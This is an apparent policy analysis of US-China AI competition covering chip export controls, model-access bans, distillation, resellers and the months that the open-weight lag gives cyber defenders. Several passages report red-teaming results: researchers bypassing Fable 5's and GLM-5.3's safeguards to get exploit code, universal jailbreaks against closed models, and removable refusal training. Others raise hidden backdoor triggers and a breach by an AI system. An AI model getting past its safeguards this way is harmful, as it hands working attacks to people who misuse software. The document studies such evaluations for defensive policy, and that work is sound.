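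Selling more chips in China is easier than replacing Nvidia for training. Blablová and Rahman found that developers used Western hardware to train over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024. SMIC, the company that makes most of Huawei's chips, reportedly gets fewer than half of its 7-nanometer chips to work, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC. Huawei's programming tools are also much less mature than Nvidia's, and the company has had to send engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to get their software running. Blablová and Rahman expected China to stay at least one generation behind in hardware.

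Anthropic notes that Beijing was already spending heavily on chipmaking before 2022, so the controls didn't create its ambition to make its own chips. It cites an analysis in which Huawei's output falls to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027, half the 2026 figure. Huawei's output could still be growing, since Nvidia is growing so fast, but the falling percentage means that substitution isn't closing the gap yet.

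Graylin also says the chip shortage has forced Chinese companies such as DeepSeek to become more efficient. But DeepSeek published many of its methods, so American companies can use them too. Anthropic replies, much as Epoch AI does, that finding better algorithms also takes computing power.

Export controls cost American sellers money, but the total is hard to calculate. Huang warned that the 2025 restriction on the H20 would cost Nvidia $5.5 billion. While demand exceeds supply, however, companies can sell many of the same chips to other buyers. After the rule on remote access, data centers in Asia began approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times. The price of renting a B300 fell only 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November.

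The importance of a future Chinese chip industry depends on when AI will matter most. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, so it has little reason to worry about Chinese chips that might match Nvidia's years later. Graylin sees no point at which the competition ends, though he accepts that some controls could buy time in a conflict. In his view, the US would suffer a lasting loss of influence if China no longer needed American chips, even if Chinese models were further behind for the next few years.

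## What can bans on access to models achieve?

Bans on access limit who can use finished models, whereas chip controls limit the hardware that Chinese companies can use to build models. The effect of a ban depends on who imposes it.

| Ban | Example | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| A developer refuses customers by country or owner | OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic in 2025 | China's lag |
| A government stops or reverses a model's release | Withdrawal of two Anthropic models, June 2026 | China's lag |
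| A government keeps foreign models out of its own market | Proposals against Chinese open-weight models, November 2026 | What Americans use and depend on |

### Refusing customers

OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, and in July 2024 it began blocking Chinese developers who used its models through its API. Anthropic had a similar ban, but Chinese companies got around it through subsidiaries in other countries, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). So in September 2025 Anthropic barred organizations under Chinese control wherever they operate, including any that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by Chinese companies.

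The new rule didn't stop the traffic. Five months later Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with three Chinese developers, and later counted 151 million with Alibaba alone between May and July 2026. Nobody knows how much larger the totals would have been without the rule.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Some American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

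Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that the government has not published the order, although an official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The fullest account is Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same problems to weaker models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit code.

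If that is right, the order did not deny China any capability that the Amazon method had exposed, because a Chinese model already had it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. Officials may also have worried that if the safeguards failed on a harmless request, they would fail on a dangerous one.

The order may have limited distillation as a side effect. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5, and the administration says Moonshot distilled Fable 5 to build it. But Fable 5 was available for only 18 of those days, three in June and 15 in July. K3 still came close to Fable 5 on some tests, so either 18 days were enough or Fable 5's outputs didn't matter much.

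### When does a ban lengthen the lag?

A ban can delay a follower only if the follower is waiting for the outputs of the banned model. Suppose a Chinese company will finish its own training three months after an American model is ready, and then needs a month to train on that model's outputs. It launches after four months. If the American company withholds its model for the first two months, the Chinese launch date doesn't change. If it withholds the model for five months, the Chinese company launches after six, unless it trains on another model's outputs or decides to skip that step.

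Doing without a teacher puts a ceiling on what any ban can achieve, because the lag can't grow by more than the time that distillation saves. If distillation cuts the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of s, a perfect ban would add

extra lag in years = ln(s) / ln(12.3)

where 12.3 is the yearly growth in effective compute used earlier. A threefold saving is worth about five months and a sixfold saving nearly nine. Epoch AI's guess was that the saving is several-fold but less than tenfold, so even a perfect ban would probably add no more than about 11 months. If resellers let the follower keep half of a sixfold saving, the ban would add only a little over three months.

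These figures are probably too high. Chinese developers publish their weights, so one company that has trained on an American model can pass much of the benefit to the others, as CNAS points out. Followers also add skill of their own. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* gives a counterexample to a White House memo from April 2026, which held that distilled models don't match the originals. Z.ai allegedly distilled GLM-5.1 from Claude Opus 4.6, yet GLM-5.1 did better than Opus on a private set of ten simulated break-ins that used real vulnerabilities, one of them at a major American bank, so Z.ai can't have copied that advantage from Opus.

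### Resellers and routers

Access to Claude is easy to buy in China. Resellers known as transfer stations pass customers' requests through servers abroad, mostly in Hong Kong and Singapore, using accounts that hide who the customers are. CNAS found that the leading Claude reseller on Chinese shopping sites had made more than 50,000 sales. Another reseller, CloseAI, lists the cost of getting banned as an ordinary operating expense and claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients.

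Legitimate companies also make bans harder to enforce. Routing services such as OpenRouter send requests to many models under their own credentials, so the developer doesn't see the customer behind them. Amazon's cloud service, which sells access to Claude, promises customers not to share their requests or the answers with the model's developer. If a company splits its requests among several such services, each service sees only a small part of the campaign.

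CNAS wants American companies to share coded fingerprints of suspicious requests, as social media companies do with terrorist videos. It also wants the president to use emergency powers to forbid American companies from serving named foreign ones. It argued in early June that blacklisting a reseller might not be enough, because the Commerce Department did not count a model's answers as something export controls cover, so American companies might still be allowed to serve the reseller. Ten days later the department used export controls to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Without the text of the order, outsiders can't tell whether the department has changed its reading of the law.

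### How quickly a ban has to start

Withdrawing a model doesn't erase the answers that a rival has already collected. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek collected 12.1 million exchanges with Claude in 14 days in July 2026, or about 860,000 a day. Lambert estimates that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. At that rate, DeepSeek would have needed four to eleven hours to collect 4 billion tokens, the amount it used to train its small R1 models. If nine-tenths of the text was repetition, it would have needed two to five days.

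Developers also switch quickly to new models. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, according to CNAS. At that pace, an order that arrives three days after a release would come after developers had already started using the model.

A ban can still hinder a follower that has already had access to a stronger model. The follower can store the model's written answers and train on them for months, but if it uses the stronger model to grade its own model's attempts, it needs access throughout training.

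### Mythos Preview as a test

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations through Project Glasswing instead of selling it to everyone. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) explains that the company worried most about the model's ability to turn software flaws into complete attacks. The limited release is a partial natural experiment. Chinese developers had little chance to train on Mythos Preview's outputs, so if catching up requires a model's outputs, they should have taken unusually long to match its hacking skill.

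Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, a little over four months after Mythos Preview, and planned to publish the weights two weeks later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis from Anthropic, that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview can. In July AISI had estimated the open-weight lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025. GLM-5.3 was at the short end of that newer range. Kimi K3.1 Pro took about six and a half months to match Mythos Preview's general ability, although that comparison uses different tests.

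The models have a similar ability, but they aren't equal. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that, in results Z.ai published, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored 78.0%.

Z.ai's method helps explain the speed. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and the company attributes all the gains to more reinforcement learning and artificial training environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai let the model practice hacking tasks in controlled settings. A program can often check whether an attack worked, so this kind of practice doesn't require a stronger model as teacher. Rivals also knew that such a model was possible because Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview.

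The experiment is messy, however, because Fable 5 went on sale two months after Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's models were available throughout. According to Anthropic, Z.ai switched to other models when Fable 5's filters got in its way. So Chinese developers still had several models to learn from after losing access to one.

The episode is good evidence that withholding one model while similar ones stay on sale doesn't guarantee a longer lag. We can't tell from it what would have happened if every American company had held back, or if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview freely in April. If Anthropic had done so, GLM-5.3 might have come out in June, or on the same day it did. Hacking is also easier to check automatically than most skills, so withholding a model might do more to protect abilities that are hard to grade, such as engineering judgment.

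### Keeping Chinese models out of the United States

In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies (House Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). In November the chairmen of the Select Committee and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) proposed also keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They had investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, all of which used Chinese models, for work including customer service, coding and inventory (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

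An American ban on using Chinese models takes no chips, data or American models away from Chinese developers, so it has almost no effect on the lag. The developers might lose some paying customers, but many American companies run the weights on their own servers and pay the developer nothing.

The chairmen are worried about dependence. Congress heard warnings about the Chinese network equipment makers Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but small carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked, and the government later set up a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairmen fear that AI will be worse, since anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from.

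The comparison is only partly convincing. A downloaded model keeps working without its developer, so Beijing can't switch it off. Companies depend on Chinese developers mainly for the next version and its license terms, which have become stricter. Kimi K3's license requires companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in yearly revenue to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. The chairmen's point about tracing is more convincing, because a government can count radio towers far more easily than renamed copies of a file.

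Their case doesn't depend on the length of the lag, and a separate report, CNAS (2026), likewise argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do rather than by how far behind they are. The lag does affect how much a ban would harm users. On 3 December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 84 days further behind the closed frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro. A complete ban would therefore have set American users of open weights back by nearly three months, and they might have paid more too.

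### Testing before banning

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that a quick ban would fail because nobody can recall downloaded weights, and that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. It instead proposes that CAISI regularly test Chinese models and publish the results, which would cost about $60 million a year. The government would then turn the tests into standards that also apply to American models. Cloud companies and large customers might adopt the standards voluntarily, and federal purchasing rules could follow.

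This plan postpones restrictions but doesn't rule them out. The Commerce Department already has the power to stop American companies from hosting Chinese models. It could ban one company's products, as it did with the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky in 2024, or a whole category, as it did with Chinese and Russian technology for internet-connected cars in 2025. The tests would help determine which developers and uses to restrict.

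Just Security counts hidden backdoors among the things that testers can measure, while the House chairmen warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. The chairmen have the stronger argument on this point, because testers can measure how often a model falls for a known trick but can't prove that no secret trigger exists. Tests are more useful for finding common weaknesses. For example, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the request mentioned topics that Beijing considers sensitive.

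Testing also requires an agency that can run the tests and publish the results. CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months. In an August 2026 letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Ro Khanna complained that CAISI had lost two directors since April and had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. A separate bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). It includes neither bans nor compulsory tests.

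### What bans cost

Refusing customers costs money immediately. Anthropic's 2025 ownership rule put hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue at risk, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). The June order cut off customers everywhere for 19 days. To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time but also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests.

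Bans also reduce outside scrutiny. Outside researchers at Amazon found the hole in Fable 5's safeguards, and they could do so only because they had access. Taken literally, the June order also covered the staff of Britain's AISI, whose tests of closed models are one of the main sources on the lag in hacking ability.

Withholding models also makes the frontier harder to measure. Because few outsiders could test Mythos Preview, scaling01's estimate of its score on Epoch AI's index had a 90% interval eight points wide. At the frontier's recent pace, eight points is almost seven months of progress.

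A ban that widens the gap can even appear to narrow it if the gap is measured between release dates. In the earlier example, withholding the American model for five months delays the Chinese launch from four months to six after the American model was ready. But the lag between release dates falls from four months to one, because the American model also went on sale five months later.

Bans also help rival suppliers. The absence of ChatGPT helped Chinese models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu grow, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Z.ai now uses American restrictions in its marketing. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted release of Mythos and argued that small security teams and open-source programmers need such tools too. A foreign company that lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June has a good reason to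 keep a Chinese model on its own servers, where neither the US government nor Anthropic can turn it off.

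## How much time does the lag give defenders against misuse?

Criminals can misuse a model from any country, so defenders need to know when a dangerous capability will become available without safeguards. The preparation window normally starts when a closed American model first shows the capability and ends when a developer in any country publishes the weights of a comparable model.

The lag gave defenders about 4.7 months in the case of Claude Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits, or working attacks on software flaws. That counts from 7 April 2026, when selected organizations got the model, to 28 August, when Z.ai planned to publish the weights of GLM-5.3. Counting from Anthropic's first internal use in February gives 6.1 months, but defenders outside the company didn't have the model then.

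The lag can give defenders less time if someone steals a closed model's weights or gets past its safeguards. Some misuse also doesn't require frontier capabilities. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks.

### Why nobody can undo an open release

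The developer of a closed model sees the requests sent to it and can filter them, ban customers, repair a safeguard that fails, or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. As AISI points out, a developer that publishes weights gives up all these options for good. People can copy the file, share it and run it on machines that nobody monitors. The main safeguard left is the model's refusal training, which anyone with the weights can often reverse.

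Even with that training intact, open-weight models refuse less. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 hacking requests that CAISI gave it with a clearly stated malicious purpose, even when the testers added a public jailbreak, a prompt written to get around safeguards. But it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to build exploits without saying why. The second result matters more because attackers don't need to state their purpose. CAISI regards its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since it tried only prompts and did not alter the weights.

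The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports similar findings from the nonprofit SaferAI. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that the nonprofit couldn't finish the hacking test.

GLM-5.3 was little better protected. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts using simple techniques that never worked on Claude when its safeguards were on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and a different set of techniques might have made Claude look worse. Closed models can have weak safeguards too, though their developers can at least repair them. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

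According to Axios, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. The delay lengthened the window from 129 days to 143, or 11%. OpenAI and Anthropic also limit access, but with no set end date. Both require organizations to register before using the models that are best at building exploits, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

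### How far behind are open-weight models at hacking?

Most estimates fall between four and seven months. AISI's July 2026 analysis has the most detailed design, with 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code. A person with a technical background but little security experience could typically solve 18 of them, while 25 require one to three years of experience, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten.

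On these tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both four months older, at every difficulty level. The top level had only eight tasks, so the match is least certain for the skills that matter most.

AISI also tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, and it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading model at hacking, so V4 Pro's lag on this test was more than seven months. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

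AISI hasn't described in detail the internal tests behind its earlier figure for 2025, six to ten months, so it is hard to judge how much the window has shrunk.

In the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. The steps aren't equally hard, so the difference in steps can't be converted into a lag in months. K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, and the testers concluded from this that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in. A real network with active defenders would be harder to attack.

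Two groups tested the stronger GLM-5.3 in October. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking. GLM-5.3 scored highest among open-weight models, matching the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, more than any other open model the firm has tested.

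In July, AISI warned that its results couldn't predict whether open-weight models would match the big jumps in hacking ability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) comes close to answering this. On three new simulated networks with stronger defenses, K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, although neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot had deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits, but the model evidently kept enough skill for these attacks. AISI concludes that the gap is broadly unchanged.

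| Published | Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at the same level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2026 | AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 |
| Jul 2026 | AISI, 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| Jul 2026 | AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 |
| Jul 2026 | CAISI, hacking scale | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Oct 2026 | Lee and Barry, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier | 6 to 7 |
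| Dec 2026 | AISI, three new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | 4.5 at launch, 5 when the weights came out |

These figures resemble the lags in general ability, and the 5.7 months that Lyptus Research measured falls in the same range.

### Biology

The evidence on biology is much thinner. The Next Web reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on biology tasks, but that estimate is too vague to plan with. AISI warns against extending its hacking results to other abilities.

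CAISI tested how willing models are to answer sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered them less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than American models. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The test scores whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct, so detailed wrong answers would make a model look as dangerous as detailed correct ones.

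A five-month window would probably help defenders less in biology than in software. Software companies can send out a fix overnight, but vaccines, hospital capacity and systems for screening orders of synthetic DNA take much longer to build. If the lag in biology is as short as the one in hacking, most of the preparation has to happen before the first dangerous model appears.

### What defenders have to do in five months

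To close a security hole in software, someone has to find it, write a fix and release the fix, and then every user has to install it. AI has greatly sped up the first two steps. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Fasano and colleagues say that the organizations with early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, though finding them is only the first step.

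The later steps, releasing and installing a fix, are slower. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* found that Firefox fixes took a median of 19 days to reach a release, and that large organizations often take many weeks or months to install updates. According to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla usually keeps bug details private for several months after releasing a fix, to protect people who are slow to update.

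Suppose a software company gets Mythos Preview on the day of its launch. It takes 30 days to find and confirm a flaw, 30 days to write and test the fix, and 19 days to release it, and a customer installs the update 60 days later. The whole process takes 139 days, 4 days less than the 143 days between the launch and the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights. A customer that needs 90 days to install the update would be exposed for 26 days after the weights are released. Most software companies had no access to Mythos Preview in April, so they started later.

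Releasing a fix also draws attention to the flaw. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report Epoch AI's October 2026 finding that an open-weight model can turn published fixes into working attacks before users receive the fixes. Once such a model is available, installing fixes sooner after they are published may protect people more than another month of preparation would.

A programmer's blog post, *a year to fix security* (jyn.dev), likewise treats getting fixes onto people's machines as the hard part. Defenders also have to keep their systems running while they change them, which limits how freely they can let AI act. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says defenders can't use AI the same way attackers do but can still do a lot with it, according to *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026). Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, is fairly optimistic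 about large software companies. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, which Whitehouse sees as a sign that established companies and their customers are benefiting from a forced correction.

### From servers to home computers

The largest open-weight models need powerful servers, which most people have to rent. The hosting company can notice suspicious use and close the account, but this last check disappears when an equally capable model can run on a home computer.

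Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. If the best open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, a capability would reach home computers at most five to eight months after it appears in an open-weight model. Epoch AI's finding is more than a year old and concerns general performance, so it may not hold for hacking.

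The delay can be far shorter for anyone willing to spend more. Soon after GLM-5.3, Z.ai published GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter it needs 160 gigabytes of memory, about five times what the largest consumer graphics cards have, but jyn.dev estimates that hardware costing $5,000 to $15,000 can run it. In jyn.dev's view, Flash is also good enough at hacking to need almost no human help. Epoch AI and Irregular tested the full GLM-5.3, so their results don't settle whether that is true.

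Running costs are low too. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. With cheap models, attackers can try more targets, but a small charity or town council can also check its own systems.

### Should the window be longer, or should defenders use it better?

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI wants developers to keep dangerous capabilities out of open models. He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that open models "potentially present a higher risk", but he wants safety tests for all powerful models, open or closed. The White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly doesn't yet cover open-source models.

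Governments could also give defenders more time by slowing the developers of open-weight models, most of which are Chinese. By the earlier estimates, ending China's use of rented chips abroad would add 2 to 3.5 months to its lag, and stopping distillation completely would add at most about 11 months. These estimates are for general ability and probably overstate the effect on hacking, which a model can practice without learning from a stronger model.

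In a 2025 essay, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University's CSET, rejects the comparison between AI policy and nuclear nonproliferation. She argues that the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls so fast that governments can't stop that capability from spreading for long. But the first developers to reach that level pay far more than later ones, so society has time to see what is coming. Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer and wants governments to use it to make society harder to harm.

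People can want both a longer window and better use of it, but they disagree about where to put the effort. A delay is worth having only if defenders use it. Toner's approach is more robust if the window is short whatever governments do, because a faster update system or a well-protected hospital remains useful after the capability has spread.

Supporters of open weights argue that a longer window would delay their benefits. Organizations can run these models without sending data to anyone, adapt them, and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw. Some safety research also needs access to the weights. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach by an OpenAI system, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated. Axios' *China's new open-source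 model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that a security company recommended GLM-5.2 for defensive work, while hackers on Russian-language forums discussed using it.

Arguing for openness, Lambert wrote in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had been released in April. He expected that a release would have led to more security incidents, but that it would have accelerated existing dangers rather than created a new kind. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little seemed to have changed.

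Then a rush of disclosures, which people called "Black October", revealed critical flaws in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous and says that "fine" undersells the turbulence ahead. He also points out that finding a flaw is only one step toward doing harm.

The rise in disclosures in October doesn't show how much open-weight models helped attackers, because defenders who use AI to look for flaws also produce more disclosures. The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are only weak evidence for Lambert, because by then defenders had spent almost five months fixing flaws, including the 423 that Mozilla fixed in April. If Mythos Preview had been released with open weights in April, attackers could have used it against software without those fixes.

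### Who has the better model when the window closes?

By the time an open-weight model reaches a given level of capability, the leaders have already moved past it. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in a 2023 paper that this kind of lead can help with defense. As computing becomes more efficient, more people can afford a given level of capability, but everyone can also get a better model for the same money. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, and can use them to prepare before others catch up.

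Defenders' advantage depends on the pace of progress as well as the lag. If the length of hacking task that the best models can complete doubles every 5.7 months, as in the Lyptus study, an open-weight model four months behind can handle tasks about 60% as long as the leader's, and one seven months behind can handle tasks about 43% as long. For the same lag in months, faster progress gives defenders a bigger advantage, as long as they have access to the leading models.

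Mozilla's experience is the best evidence that a better model can favor defense. Mozilla says in *The zero-days are numbered* that security had long been a draw, in which the realistic aim was to make attacks too expensive for most people. It now believes defenders have a chance to win decisively. However, Mozilla controls its own code and can update Firefox quickly, so its success may not carry over to an old medical device or a factory controller whose maker no longer exists.

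The leader's advantage also shrinks when an older model is good enough for the attack. A better model elsewhere doesn't help a hospital that hasn't installed last year's updates. Attackers also need only one weakness among all the systems a defender has to protect.

A short window calls for permanent changes, because no organization can carry out an emergency repair program every five months. Software makers need routine early access to new models, and their customers need automatic updates. Governments would have to assume that any hacking ability in a closed model will be publicly available within half a year, and start protecting hospitals and power companies when the closed model appears.

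A long window gives slow organizations time to catch up and makes early-access programs more valuable. It also leaves a powerful means of attack with a few companies and whichever governments can use their models. Defenders elsewhere depend on decisions they can't influence, as foreign customers of Fable 5 learned in June 2026.
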